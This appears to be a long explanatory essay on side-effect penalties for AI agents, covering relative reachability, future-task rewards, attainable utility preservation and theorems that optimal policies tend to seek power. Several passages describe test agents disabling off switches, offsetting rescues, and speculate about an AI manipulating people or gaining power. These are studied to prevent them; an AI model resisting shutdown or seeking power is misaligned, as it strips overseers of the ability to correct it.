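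She had also suggested restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. The agent could then close the door on its way to the store, but it would gain nothing by breaking a vase it had already earned a reward for saving. This works only if rewards are rare and given for completing a task, because a reward for partial progress would reset the baseline too early. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* proposes using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would not be allowed to undo the consequences of achieving its goal, but it could undo anything else it had caused. This requires a causal graph and a goal that the designers can locate in it.

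Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses its actions for a short period together and compares the result with doing nothing for that period. It would then have a reason to close a door it had just opened, but no reason to reverse something it did years ago that other people's plans may now depend on. The agent would still do some bad offsetting within the period, and it would not count effects that appear afterward. A long-running agent needs such a limit anyway because, as Krakovna pointed out, the world in which it has done nothing since the start grows less like the actual one over time, and eventually has little relevance to what the agent should do next.

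### From unreachability to relative reachability

The crude measure used so far depends on someone deciding that the dish and the vase are what matter. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a rule that applies to any environment, and based it on which states the agent can still get to. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

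where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729, and a state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and reachability is the highest probability with which the agent could ever arrive.

The simplest penalty of this kind is unreachability, $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, which measures how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything it can't undo, so an agent receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, a blog post on the same work, calls this a "what the hell effect". An agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette receives the full penalty for the first egg,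 so the penalty gives it no further reason to avoid damaging the rest of the kitchen.

Relative reachability considers every state instead of only the baseline:

$$\text{penalty}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;R(s';z_i)-R(s;z_i)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $s'$ is the baseline, and $z_1$ to $z_n$ are all the states of the environment. For each state $z_i$, the formula takes its reachability from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the present state. If the result is negative, meaning the state has become easier to reach, the formula replaces it with zero. The penalty is the average of these losses.

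An example in the paper's appendix has two vases, each intact or broken, which gives four states. Suppose the vases stand on a table, pushing either one off breaks it permanently, and the agent's task is to do nothing. In the baseline, both vases are intact and the agent could still reach all four states. Then the agent pushes the left vase off. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the reachabilities are as follows.

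| State | From the baseline | After the push | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vases intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the left vase broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the right vase broken | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both vases broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two of the four states remain reachable, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If the agent then pushes off the right vase, only one state remains reachable and the penalty rises to 0.75. Unreachability is 1 after the first push and stays at 1 after the second.

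A penalty on any change also penalizes the agent for preventing damage. Suppose the left vase is about to fall by itself and the agent catches it. In the baseline state the left vase is broken and two states are reachable, while all four are reachable from the agent's state. Relative reachability is 0 because no state has become harder to reach. If the formula used the absolute size of each difference, the penalty would be 0.5, the same as for breaking a vase that would have survived. Krakovna blames this symmetry for the offsetting in the Vase world, because an agent penalized as much for a rescue as for a breakage has a reason to reverse the rescue.

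Relative reachability depends on which states can still be reached, not only on how many. Suppose the right vase is about to fall, and the agent saves it but breaks the left one. Two states are reachable with or without the agent's action, so a measure that only counted reachable states, as empowerment roughly does, would show no change. Relative reachability is 0.25, because the state in which only the right vase is broken was reachable from the baseline and no longer is.

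With $\gamma_r$ below 1, the penalty also covers changes the agent could reverse, since undoing them takes time. If someone could glue the vase back together, states with an intact vase would still be reachable after the push, but reaching them would take longer because of the repair, so the agent would incur a small penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the formula as one of a family. Some members replace the reachability of states with another kind of value, such as how well the agent could pursue various goals, which is the basis of attainable utility. Members also differ in how they treat gains. The truncated version sets gains to zero, as above, while the absolute version penalizes gains and losses alike.

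### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, in truncated and absolute versions. They tested most of these both with and without discounting. The tests ran in the two conveyor-belt worlds and the Box world, the box-pushing grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for every action in every state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs. Performance is 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the undesired one.

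For each penalty, the researchers tried values of λ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a score that the agent never saw and that reflected what the designers actually wanted. Because each penalty was judged at the best setting found, a failure is good evidence against it, but a success is weaker evidence in its favor, since a designer in a new environment has no such score for choosing λ.

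The conveyor-belt worlds test whether the penalty itself causes harm. Agents without any penalty did well, scoring 0.8 in the Sushi world and 0.98 in the Vase world. With the starting state as baseline, agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 in the Sushi world because they took the dish off the belt. With either inaction baseline, agents scored close to 1 under every penalty.

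Unreachability also avoided interference with the starting-state baseline, but only because the penalty stopped affecting the agent's choices. Once the belt has moved, the agent can't restore the starting state, so the penalty stays at its maximum whatever the agent does. Krakovna later described this as an artifact of the gridworld.

In the Vase world, every penalty worked with the starting-state and stepwise-inaction baselines. The choice between truncated and absolute versions mattered only when the baseline was inaction since the start. With that baseline, every absolute version led the agent to put the vase back, since the rescue counted as a change. Truncated relative reachability without discounting avoided this because the agent can reverse the rescue at any time, so it loses no states and has no penalty to offset. With discounting, truncated relative reachability failed completely,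 because states with a broken vase take a few more steps to reach when the vase is on the floor than from the baseline, where it is already broken. Truncated, discounted attainable utility sometimes avoided offsetting, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to incomplete learning.

The Box world tests for an ordinary side effect. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right, where it can still be moved. Neither push is fully reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The unreachability penalty is therefore 1 for both pushes, and agents with that penalty took the short path and scored 0 under every baseline. Agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1 under every baseline, because a box in the corner rules out many more states than a box against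 a wall.

A fourth world, however, gave a reason to penalize gains. In it, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached the goal. When the baseline was inaction since the start, the agent disabled the switch under the truncated versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, but not under the absolute versions. An agent that stays on can reach more than one that has been switched off, and only the absolute versions penalize that gain. But they also discourage beneficial changes, so the designer has to choose between an agent that is free to improve things and one that is less inclined to resist being switched off.

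### Rewarding the agent for what it could do next

Relative reachability seemed plausible and passed these tests, but its inventors had no deeper argument for the formula. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* supplies one by asking why side effects matter. If nobody were ever going to use the room again, a broken vase would make no difference. It matters because somebody may later want the agent to put flowers in it. Krakovna and her co-authors therefore reward the agent, while it carries out its present task, for remaining able to carry out an unknown later one:

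$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\lambda\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s)$$

Each possible future task $i$ is to reach one particular state, and $F(i)$ is the task's probability, which the paper makes equal for all states. $V_i(s)$ is the expected value of $\gamma^{N}$, where $N$ is the number of steps the agent would need, so it is the same as the reachability of that state. $D(s)$ is 1 if the present task has just ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, as though the task had a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at each step. The parameter λ sets the weight of the future tasks relative to the present one. If the only future task were to return to the starting state, the agent would have the older reversibility reward.

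As it stands, this formula encourages the agent to interfere, because eaten sushi is no use for any later task that involves sushi. The paper demonstrates this with a world of two states, which can stand for a whole dish and one that someone has eaten. If the agent does nothing, the first state irreversibly turns into the second. The agent can prevent this by holding on to the dish. Suppose γ is 0.9, λ is 1, and each state has a probability of one half of being the future goal. From the second step on, doing nothing earns a total of 0.45, because only the goal of an eaten dish remains achievable, while holding on to the dish earns 0.855, because both goals remain achievable.

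The paper uses this comparison to define an incentive to interfere. An agent has this incentive if, with the task reward removed, some policy scores better than the baseline policy, such as always taking the no-op.

To remove the incentive, the authors add an imaginary reference agent, which follows the baseline policy during the present task. When the future task begins, both agents set off for the goal from wherever they are, and the real agent earns its reward only when both have arrived. If one gets there first, it waits. The value of a future task becomes

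$$V_i(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\big]$$

where $s'$ is the reference agent's state. In the two-state world, the reference agent has let the person eat the dish and can never reach a goal that requires it, so saving the dish earns nothing for that goal. It also puts the agent one step further from the other goal. Holding on to the dish now earns 0.405, and doing nothing still earns 0.45.

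The same reasoning works in any deterministic world, where each action has a single certain outcome. The larger of the two step counts is never smaller than the reference agent's own, so no policy can earn more from future tasks than the baseline policy does. Suppose a state is two steps from the baseline and four steps from where the agent is. The agent earns $0.9^4$, about 0.656, where the baseline policy would have earned $0.9^2$, or 0.81. The shortfall of about 0.154 is exactly the loss that relative reachability assigns to that state. If the agent were only one step away, it would still earn 0.81, and relative reachability doesn't count gains either. In deterministic worlds, the two methods therefore create the same incentives if they use the same baseline, which in this paper is inaction since the start.

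Filan pointed out that the definition of interference only determines which policy should be best when there is no task. It doesn't rank the other policies, and that ranking matters once the agent has a task and must depart from the baseline. Krakovna agreed that the definition was incomplete.

The proof also fails in a world with chance events. In the paper's example, a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. If the algorithm simulates the agent's world and the reference agent's world independently and the agent does nothing, the vase stays intact in both worlds with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Guarding the vase raises this to 0.9, so the agent has a reason to stop the person. The authors suggest using the same chance events in both worlds, which makes the probability 0.9 whether or not the agent guards the vase. A simulator can do this by reusing its random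 numbers, but nobody knows how to do it outside a simulation.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* recommends the opposite approach of comparing the probabilities of outcomes, as Armstrong and Levinstein did, so that chaotic effects on things like the weather don't discourage the agent from acting at all. But an agent could keep the probabilities the same by stopping the person every time and breaking the vase itself in 10% of cases. Comparing probabilities would miss both the interference and the breakage, which a comparison of particular futures would count.

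The authors tested the future-task reward in the Sushi and Box worlds, in a world with a vase on the shortest path to the goal, and in two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban with two or three boxes and as many coins. In Sokoban, the agent had to collect the coins, which then disappeared, so completing the task required irreversible actions. The agent could reach the coins faster by pushing boxes where it could never retrieve them. The table shows the average number of interferences (in the Sushi world) or side effects (in the others) per episode. The approximate versions use a neural network to estimate how hard each goal is to reach.

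| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase on path | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

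The reversibility reward protected only the vase on the path, where the agent could reach its goal without doing anything irreversible. In the coin worlds, collecting the first coin made the starting state unreachable, and the agent then treated the boxes as carelessly as an agent with no extra reward. The exact future-task method with a baseline made no mistakes wherever it could run, but it ran out of memory with three coins. The neural network could run with three coins, but it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

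The authors chose λ more realistically than in the earlier experiments. They used the largest value that still let the agent earn the full task reward, or at least 90% of it for the approximate version. A designer could do this without knowing which side effects to look for.

A related idea appears in robot planning, where later tasks matter because they take the robot effort. In one example from *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot has to move coloured blocks one task at a time. If the planner considers only the present task, the robot puts a white block in the blue region and has to move it again for the next task. If the planner also estimates the effort future tasks will take, the robot moves the block straight to the white region, which takes slightly more effort at the start.

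### What the methods need to know

Both methods need a list of possible states and an estimate of how hard it is to get from one to another. A room with 30 objects, each either broken or intact, has more than a billion states and about $10^{18}$ pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that the exact formula isn't practical beyond gridworlds and proposed using a sample of representative states. The future-task experiments did this with 10 randomly chosen goals at a time. A sample can miss something important. For example, the agent incurs no penalty for breaking a vase if none of the sampled goals involves one.

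In a large world, an agent may also be unable to reach an exact state but able to reach a very similar one. An appendix to the relative reachability paper therefore gives partial credit for similar states, which requires a measure of how similar two states are. If the description of a state includes the position of every air molecule, the agent can never return to that state. Krakovna suggested in the AXRP interview that the description should be as coarse as possible while still distinguishing the things people care about.

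Some harms also don't reduce anyone's options. Krakovna noted in 2018 that people may object to a change even if every state remains as reachable as before. For example, a robot could read a private letter and put it back exactly where it was without making any state of the room harder to reach.

The baselines also require the agent to know what would happen if it did nothing. In the relative reachability experiments, the agent used a perfect model of the environment to work this out. In the future-task experiments, it learned from its own experience of taking the no-op, and assumed that the world would stay the same wherever it hadn't tried it. This gave similar results in these small worlds, but the assumption would be dangerous if, for example, the agent were near a moving belt it had never watched.

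A gridworld has a built-in no-op action. For a robot or program in the real world, "doing nothing" could mean freezing, switching off, returning control to a person or finishing the current movement safely, and these have different consequences. The future-task paper leaves the choice of baseline policy outside its scope.

### When doing nothing is itself harmful

Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it takes the no-op at any point, the car leaves the road and crashes. Under stepwise inaction, the crash is the baseline, so the agent incurs no penalty for harm that the crash would have done anyway, such as spilling coffee all over the seats. An absolute measure also counts ordinary steering as a very large impact, because staying on the road keeps many states reachable that the crash would have made unreachable.

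A baseline of inaction since the start avoids this if the car begins parked, because in the baseline the car never moves. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* points out that an agent may take over from a human driver on a highway. The car is then already moving, and doing nothing from that moment also ends in a crash.

Rollouts cause a related difficulty even when the agent's action is safe, because they assume that the agent does nothing afterward. In the same paper's example, an agent that jumps can plan its landing, but the rollout predicts what would happen if it jumped and then did nothing. Likewise, a car that begins to change lanes would drift across the road in the rollout and hit the barrier. The paper suggests assuming instead that the agent will continue with its current policy. This makes the prediction more accurate, but the penalty then depends on a policy that the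 agent is still learning.

A better default for the car would be to follow the road. The relative reachability paper mentions this but notes that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Experts could write a safe policy for each kind of machine, although this takes time and isn't always possible. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a less capable policy as the default, so that the penalty would measure how far the agent departs from normal, competent behaviour.

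Each of these proposals changes the purpose of the baseline. Krakovna argues that the baseline should represent what happens by default, not what ought to happen. It is meant to keep the agent from being held responsible for events it didn't cause, and a default can do this even if its outcome is bad. A baseline of careful driving is a judgment about how the car should behave, and somebody has to make such a judgment separately for cars, surgical robots and power stations.

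## Preserving the ability to achieve other goals

Relative reachability treats the loss of every state as equally serious, although people would miss some states far more than others. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, thought that researchers were wrong to focus on the state of the world. In *Attainable Utility Theory*, a forum post from 2019, he proposed that an event has an impact on someone when it changes how well they expect to be able to get what they want. If a robot breaks a vase, the vase's owner can no longer put flowers in it. A neighbour with no interest in the vase loses nothing, although the change to the room is the same for both people.

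Readers of the post looked for counterexamples to the definition. One suggested a taxi driver who doesn't care where he drives. When a passenger names an address, the driver's plans for the next hour change completely, so the reader considered the news impactful. Turner replied that the driver has only learned something, because he can still get what he wants just as well. Another reader imagined a planet that nobody on Earth can affect, where joy and suffering cancel out exactly by one's own moral standards. The reader thought its destruction would still feel like a big deal. Turner said it wouldn't feel that way to him, but admitted that other people might define the feeling differently. Neither case much weakens the definition as a basis for a penalty, because the person has no reason to wish that an AI had prevented the change.

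A third reader thought the claim was nearly a tautology. Turner agreed but thought it was worth stating, because earlier work had focused on objects and states and hardly mentioned that people want an AI to leave them able to get what they want.

Reachability is a special case of attainable utility, which is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its present state if it tried. How easily an agent can reach a state is how well it could do if its only goal were to be in that state. Attainable utility also covers goals that don't correspond to a single state, such as keeping a floor clean or making as many widgets as possible.

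A penalty that followed Turner's definition literally would require describing what people want and what they can do, and nobody knows how to specify either. His method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures the agent's abilities rather than people's and uses a set of auxiliary rewards in place of human goals. The hope is that an agent that stays able to achieve many other goals will also stay able to achieve the one its designers should have given it.

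### The formula

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, define the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the no-op, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the Q-value of the action under the $i$-th auxiliary reward. The agent uses these auxiliary rewards only to compare acting with doing nothing for one step, which is the stepwise inaction baseline. The no-op therefore always has a penalty of zero.

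The size of the Q-values depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues therefore divide the penalty by a scale, usually the total that the agent could achieve after the no-op, and subtract the result from the task reward $R$:

$$\text{Scale}(s)=\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals, keeping the floor clean and making widgets. Its task is to drag a machine across the room, for which it earns a reward of 1. Dragging the machine dirties the floor but brings the machine closer to its materials.

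| Auxiliary goal | Q-value of the no-op | Q-value of dragging the machine | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the floor clean | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Make widgets | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | | 7 |

The penalty is 7 and the scale is 14, so the ratio is 0.5. If λ is 1, dragging the machine is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the robot drags the machine. If λ is 3, dragging it is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the robot leaves it where it is. The two options are equally good when λ is 2.

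Doubling both auxiliary rewards would double the penalty and the scale, so the ratio would stay at 0.5. Adding a constant to both, however, changes the ratio. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra reward of 0.1 on every step raises all four Q-values by 10. The differences stay the same, but the scale rises to 34 and the ratio falls to about 0.21. The robot would then drag the machine even with λ at 3, even though the extra reward doesn't change the best way to clean floors or make widgets. Turner and colleagues mention another possible scale, the penalty of some mild action, which avoids this problem because it too consists only of differences.

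### Why gains count as well as losses

Turner and colleagues penalize the robot even for becoming better at making widgets, which may seem perverse. Their reason is the one that came up in the off-switch world. If only losses of ability are penalized, an agent can avoid shutdown without penalty, for example by hiding in the factory. If any change in ability is penalized, hiding incurs a large penalty, and the agent is also discouraged from shutting itself down when nobody was going to shut it down.

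*Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner's 2020 post about the experiments, adds that an agent that gains abilities often makes things harder for others in the same environment, and that its designers may become less able to correct it. The penalty on gains is therefore meant to protect people's influence over the agent, and the penalty on losses protects the agent's usefulness to them.

However, the penalty applies to sensible precautions as well as attempts to avoid correction. Suppose a door is about to close and trap the robot in a storeroom permanently. Holding the door open would preserve the robot's abilities, just as disabling an off switch would, so the formula penalizes both. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same stepwise baseline but aims to penalize only harmful effects.

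### How a random goal can protect a vase

Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random because they had no list of goals that mattered. Each reward assigns every state of the environment a number between 0 and 1. In his post, Turner calls these rewards "nonsensical garbage" with no information about what the designers want.

These goals can still be useful because a single event often affects many goals at once. Someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, whatever they wanted to do there. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every goal that needs the widgets it makes. If most goals become easier or harder to achieve together, an agent that protects its ability to achieve a few arbitrary goals will usually protect its ability to achieve the right one too.

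In the earlier example of two vases on a table, the agent can reach all four states while both vases are intact. Suppose it is patient enough that only the best state it can reach and stay in matters. If each goal assigns every state a random value between 0 and 1, the best of the four states has an average value of 0.8. Pushing the left vase off the table leaves only two reachable states, and the better of them has an average value of 0.667. The loss of 0.133 is a sixth of what the agent could achieve before, so the ratio in the formula is about 0.167, even though none of the goals was designed with vases in mind.

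A few random goals are enough to detect the loss in this example. Each has an even chance of ranking one of the two lost states highest, which would reveal the loss. With five goals, the probability that none reveals it is only 1 in 32.

The method becomes less sensitive as the number of states grows. If the agent could reach 100 states and an action rules out 50 of them, the average best value falls only from 0.990 to 0.980. The relative reachability penalty would be 0.5 in both examples, because the agent loses half its states each time. The penalty from random goals almost disappears in the larger example because the agent can usually reach another state that is nearly as good for a given goal.

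### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, each of which presents a different temptation or trap:

- **Options:** this is the Box world again, with a crate that the agent should not trap in the corner.
- **Damage:** a person paces back and forth across the route. If the agent bumps into the person, the person disappears.
- **Correction:** the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off switch. The agent can't reach the goal without disabling it, so the best outcome is to leave the switch alone and fail the task.
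- **Offset:** this is a version of the Vase world, in which the agent should not put the rescued vase back on the belt.
- **Interference:** a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should reach its goal without blocking the pallet.

The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task. Its overall score, which it never saw, also included a deduction of 2 for the side effect. Most of the tests used 30 random auxiliary rewards, a discount factor of 0.996 and a λ of 0.67.

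The full version of AUP had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. Three variants each changed one design choice. The first used the starting state as its baseline, the second used inaction since the start, and the third penalized only losses. A model-free variant learned from experience and compared an action with the no-op one step at a time. For comparison, the researchers tested a Q-learning agent with no penalty, and relative reachability with inaction since the start as its baseline.

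| Method | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction since the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
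| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Most of the failures match those in the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues. Using the starting state as the baseline led to interference, using inaction since the start led to offsetting, and penalizing only losses led the agent to disable the off switch.

The model-free agent also disabled the switch, even though it counted gains. When it calculates the Q-value of the no-op, it assumes that it will do nothing for one step and then pursue the auxiliary goal as well as possible. For nearly every goal, this means disabling the switch one step later, so waiting has almost the same Q-value as disabling it now. Turner and colleagues give the example of an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is still running. They calculate a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty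 of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 with their discount factor.

The full version corrects this with inaction rollouts. The shutdown then appears in the baseline, and disabling the switch incurs a large penalty. But rollouts need a model of the environment, so the only method that passed all five tests required an exact model.

The outcome of the comparison with relative reachability depends more on the choice of baseline and deviation measure than on whether a method considers goals or states. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass every test if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains.

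AUP's clearer advantage is that it needs less calculation. In a world with 1,000 states, relative reachability needs a value for each of a million pairs of states, while an AUP agent with five possible actions and 30 auxiliary rewards needs 150,000 Q-values. AUP's total grows in proportion to the number of states, and relative reachability's grows with the square of that number. The AUP agent can also learn its Q-values while it learns its task. Turner and colleagues prove that the penalty and the agent's own Q-values both converge under standard assumptions about exploration and learning rates, but this doesn't guarantee that the resulting behaviour is safe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* still lists the need for an optimal Q-function for every auxiliary goal as one of the original method's three main limitations, along with the lack of a principled way to choose λ and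 the lack of any guarantee on how often the agent will do something harmful.

### What the settings reveal

When the researchers also varied the model-free agent's settings, they found that five random auxiliary rewards were enough for good results. They took this as evidence that the values of different goals rise and fall together. If they didn't, an agent would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". The evidence is limited by the size of the worlds. Correction has only about 19 states. Options has considerably more, and Turner reports that its results suffered most when the researchers used fewer auxiliary rewards.

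Low discount factors discouraged the agent from moving at all, because they led to large penalties for ordinary movement. Suppose an auxiliary goal is to reach a certain square. One step away from the square halves the goal's value with a discount factor of 0.5, but reduces it by only 0.4% with a factor of 0.996. The best discount factor in Options was about 0.996. Performance fell at values closer to 1 because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary Q-values.

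The same discount factor makes Options a fairly easy test. Each extra step around the crate reduces the agent's reward by only 0.4%, so even a weak penalty for trapping the crate can make the detour worthwhile. A task in which the careless route saved a lot of time or money would need a much stronger penalty.

The scale also sets an upper limit on λ. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals everything it could have achieved by doing nothing. This is also the scale, so their ratio is exactly 1. The reward for finishing is therefore 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. In Correction, the model-free agent left the off switch alone only when λ was above 1, presumably because it then had no reason to stay running.

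### Whether random goals track anything people want

On AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan asked Turner why preserving the ability to do random things should have anything to do with what people care about. Turner said that when he wrote the 2019 paper, he had no formal answer, only intuitive ones. For example, a dead agent can't achieve any goal, and a faster agent can achieve most goals more easily. He began his later theoretical work on power partly to explain why the method worked.

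Filan then raised a more specific objection, based on the air molecules that are also a problem for relative reachability. People care about the temperature of a room but not about where each molecule is. But a random goal over complete states would mostly be a preference for particular arrangements of molecules.

A small calculation shows how this could hide a broken vase. Suppose a random goal depends only on whether the vase is intact. For a patient agent, breaking the vase reduces the average attainable value from 0.667 to 0.5 per step, a loss of about 0.167. Now suppose the goal also depends on which of 10,000 arrangements the air is in, and that the air keeps moving between them in ways the agent can't control. The value of keeping the vase intact and the value of breaking it are now each an average of 10,000 random numbers, so both are very close to 0.5. The average loss from breaking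 the vase falls to about 0.0016, even though nobody meant to choose goals that give the vase so little weight.

Turner replied that the auxiliary goals should have the same format as the task reward, and shouldn't refer to molecules, temperature or pressure. The task reward will usually describe the world in terms of objects and their features. He pointed to later work in which the agent's designers generated an auxiliary reward from a compressed version of what the agent observed. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single random reward of this kind in much larger worlds.

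The reply works in the gridworlds, where a reward can depend on the complete state, which includes every object. It works less well for the robot that moves a box past a vase, because its task reward depends only on the box's position. Random goals of the same form would also depend only on the box's position, not on whether the vase was broken. The designers would have to choose a broader description that includes things irrelevant to the task but leaves out the air. Filan suggested that knowledge of human values enters the method through this choice, and Turner agreed, at least for modest uses such as keeping a robot from breaking things. With an AI capable of taking control from people, he worried more about it gaining power than about such damage.

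Turner and colleagues also suggest using auxiliary goals related to the agent's work. Designers could first train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keep the Q-values it learned. When they later gave it a more ambitious task, they would penalize it for anything that affected its ability to do those earlier jobs. The designers wouldn't have to list every way a vase can break, because the Q-values for handling vases would cover all of them, but they would still have to think of including vases in the training.

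### The agent's abilities and other people's

Even with well-chosen goals, the formula still measures the loss of the robot's abilities instead of people's. Filan objected that a broken vase is bad because its owner can no longer use it. Turner said he used the robot's abilities largely because they are easier to specify. Designers know which actions a robot can take, but he didn't know how to write down everything a person can do.

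He also argued for the substitution. If the robot remains able to do what people want, and people remain able to redirect it, they can still get what they want by using the robot. Its abilities therefore set a minimum for theirs. He acknowledged that the two can differ. For example, a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person.

The difference matters more when the harm is far away. In a 2021 addition to his post, Turner noted that a robot's side effects on nearby objects change its auxiliary Q-values because it might need those objects itself. An effect on the other side of the world may not change them at all. For instance, a program that deletes a stranger's photographs may remain just as able to achieve its auxiliary goals. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise observes that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options.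 The paper's alternative first limits harm to the recipient of the agent's care, then lets the agent pursue its own objective only within that limit.

The argument also assumes that doing nothing keeps the robot useful. Turner gave the example of a tree-shaped environment where the agent always has to move forward and every choice rules out some branches for good. He expected impact measures to have a lot of trouble whenever an agent has to make irreversible choices quickly and the right choice depends on what people really want.

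Finally, Turner agreed with Filan that the method depends on people being able to redirect the agent, because otherwise the agent will keep pursuing an imperfect goal, or a modest version of that goal, indefinitely. AUP helps somewhat by discouraging the agent from disabling its off switch. But Turner didn't think it would do much to stop an agent from manipulating people into never wanting to press the switch, except where manipulation is a way of gaining power.

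## Whether the penalty restrains an agent that gains power or builds helpers

Turner came to think that a very capable AI would do harm mostly by gaining power, whereas a cleaning robot does harm mostly by breaking things. In 2020 he stated the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which is that if an AI's goal differs from what people want, the best way to pursue that goal tends to be catastrophic because it involves gaining power. For example, an AI that makes paperclips could harm people without being hostile to them, because it can make more paperclips with their resources.

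Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. He gives two reasons for the conjecture. People who control their future can still achieve much of what they value, even after serious losses. And unless an AI wants to hurt people as an end in itself, it has little reason to take that control except to use it for its own goal. Turner infers that an AI that doesn't gain power won't cause a catastrophe, so designers could penalize gains in the AI's own power without describing human values. He thought the conjecture was 70% likely to be true and that, if it was, a penalty that truly captured this idea was 85% likely to prevent catastrophe.

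However, the conjecture is about the plans an AI would choose without a penalty. An AI with a penalty searches for the best plan among those that gain little power, and some of these may be catastrophic too. Krakovna gave the example of an AI that earns reward for designing new viruses in a laboratory. If a virus escapes, the pandemic could kill most people without making the AI any better at earning reward. A penalty on getting better at earning reward would discourage the AI from reading biology textbooks, but not from letting the virus out.

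### What the power theorems prove

The conjecture assumes that power is useful for most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a version of this for Markov decision processes. They define the power of a state as the reward an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

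Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected return from state $s$ under the reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

In the paper's main example, an agent can shut down permanently or enter one of two rooms. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

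These figures depend on rewards being random, so the theorems use a more general sense of "most", which counts the possible ways to reassign any reward function's values among the states. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then, under certain conditions on the environment, at least as many reassignments favour the first action as the second. In the example, the left-hand room adds one more state in which the agent can stay. An agent that maximises only its long-run average reward can therefore settle in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that avoiding shutdown is optimal here for at least three-quarters of the reassignments of any reward function, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only half.

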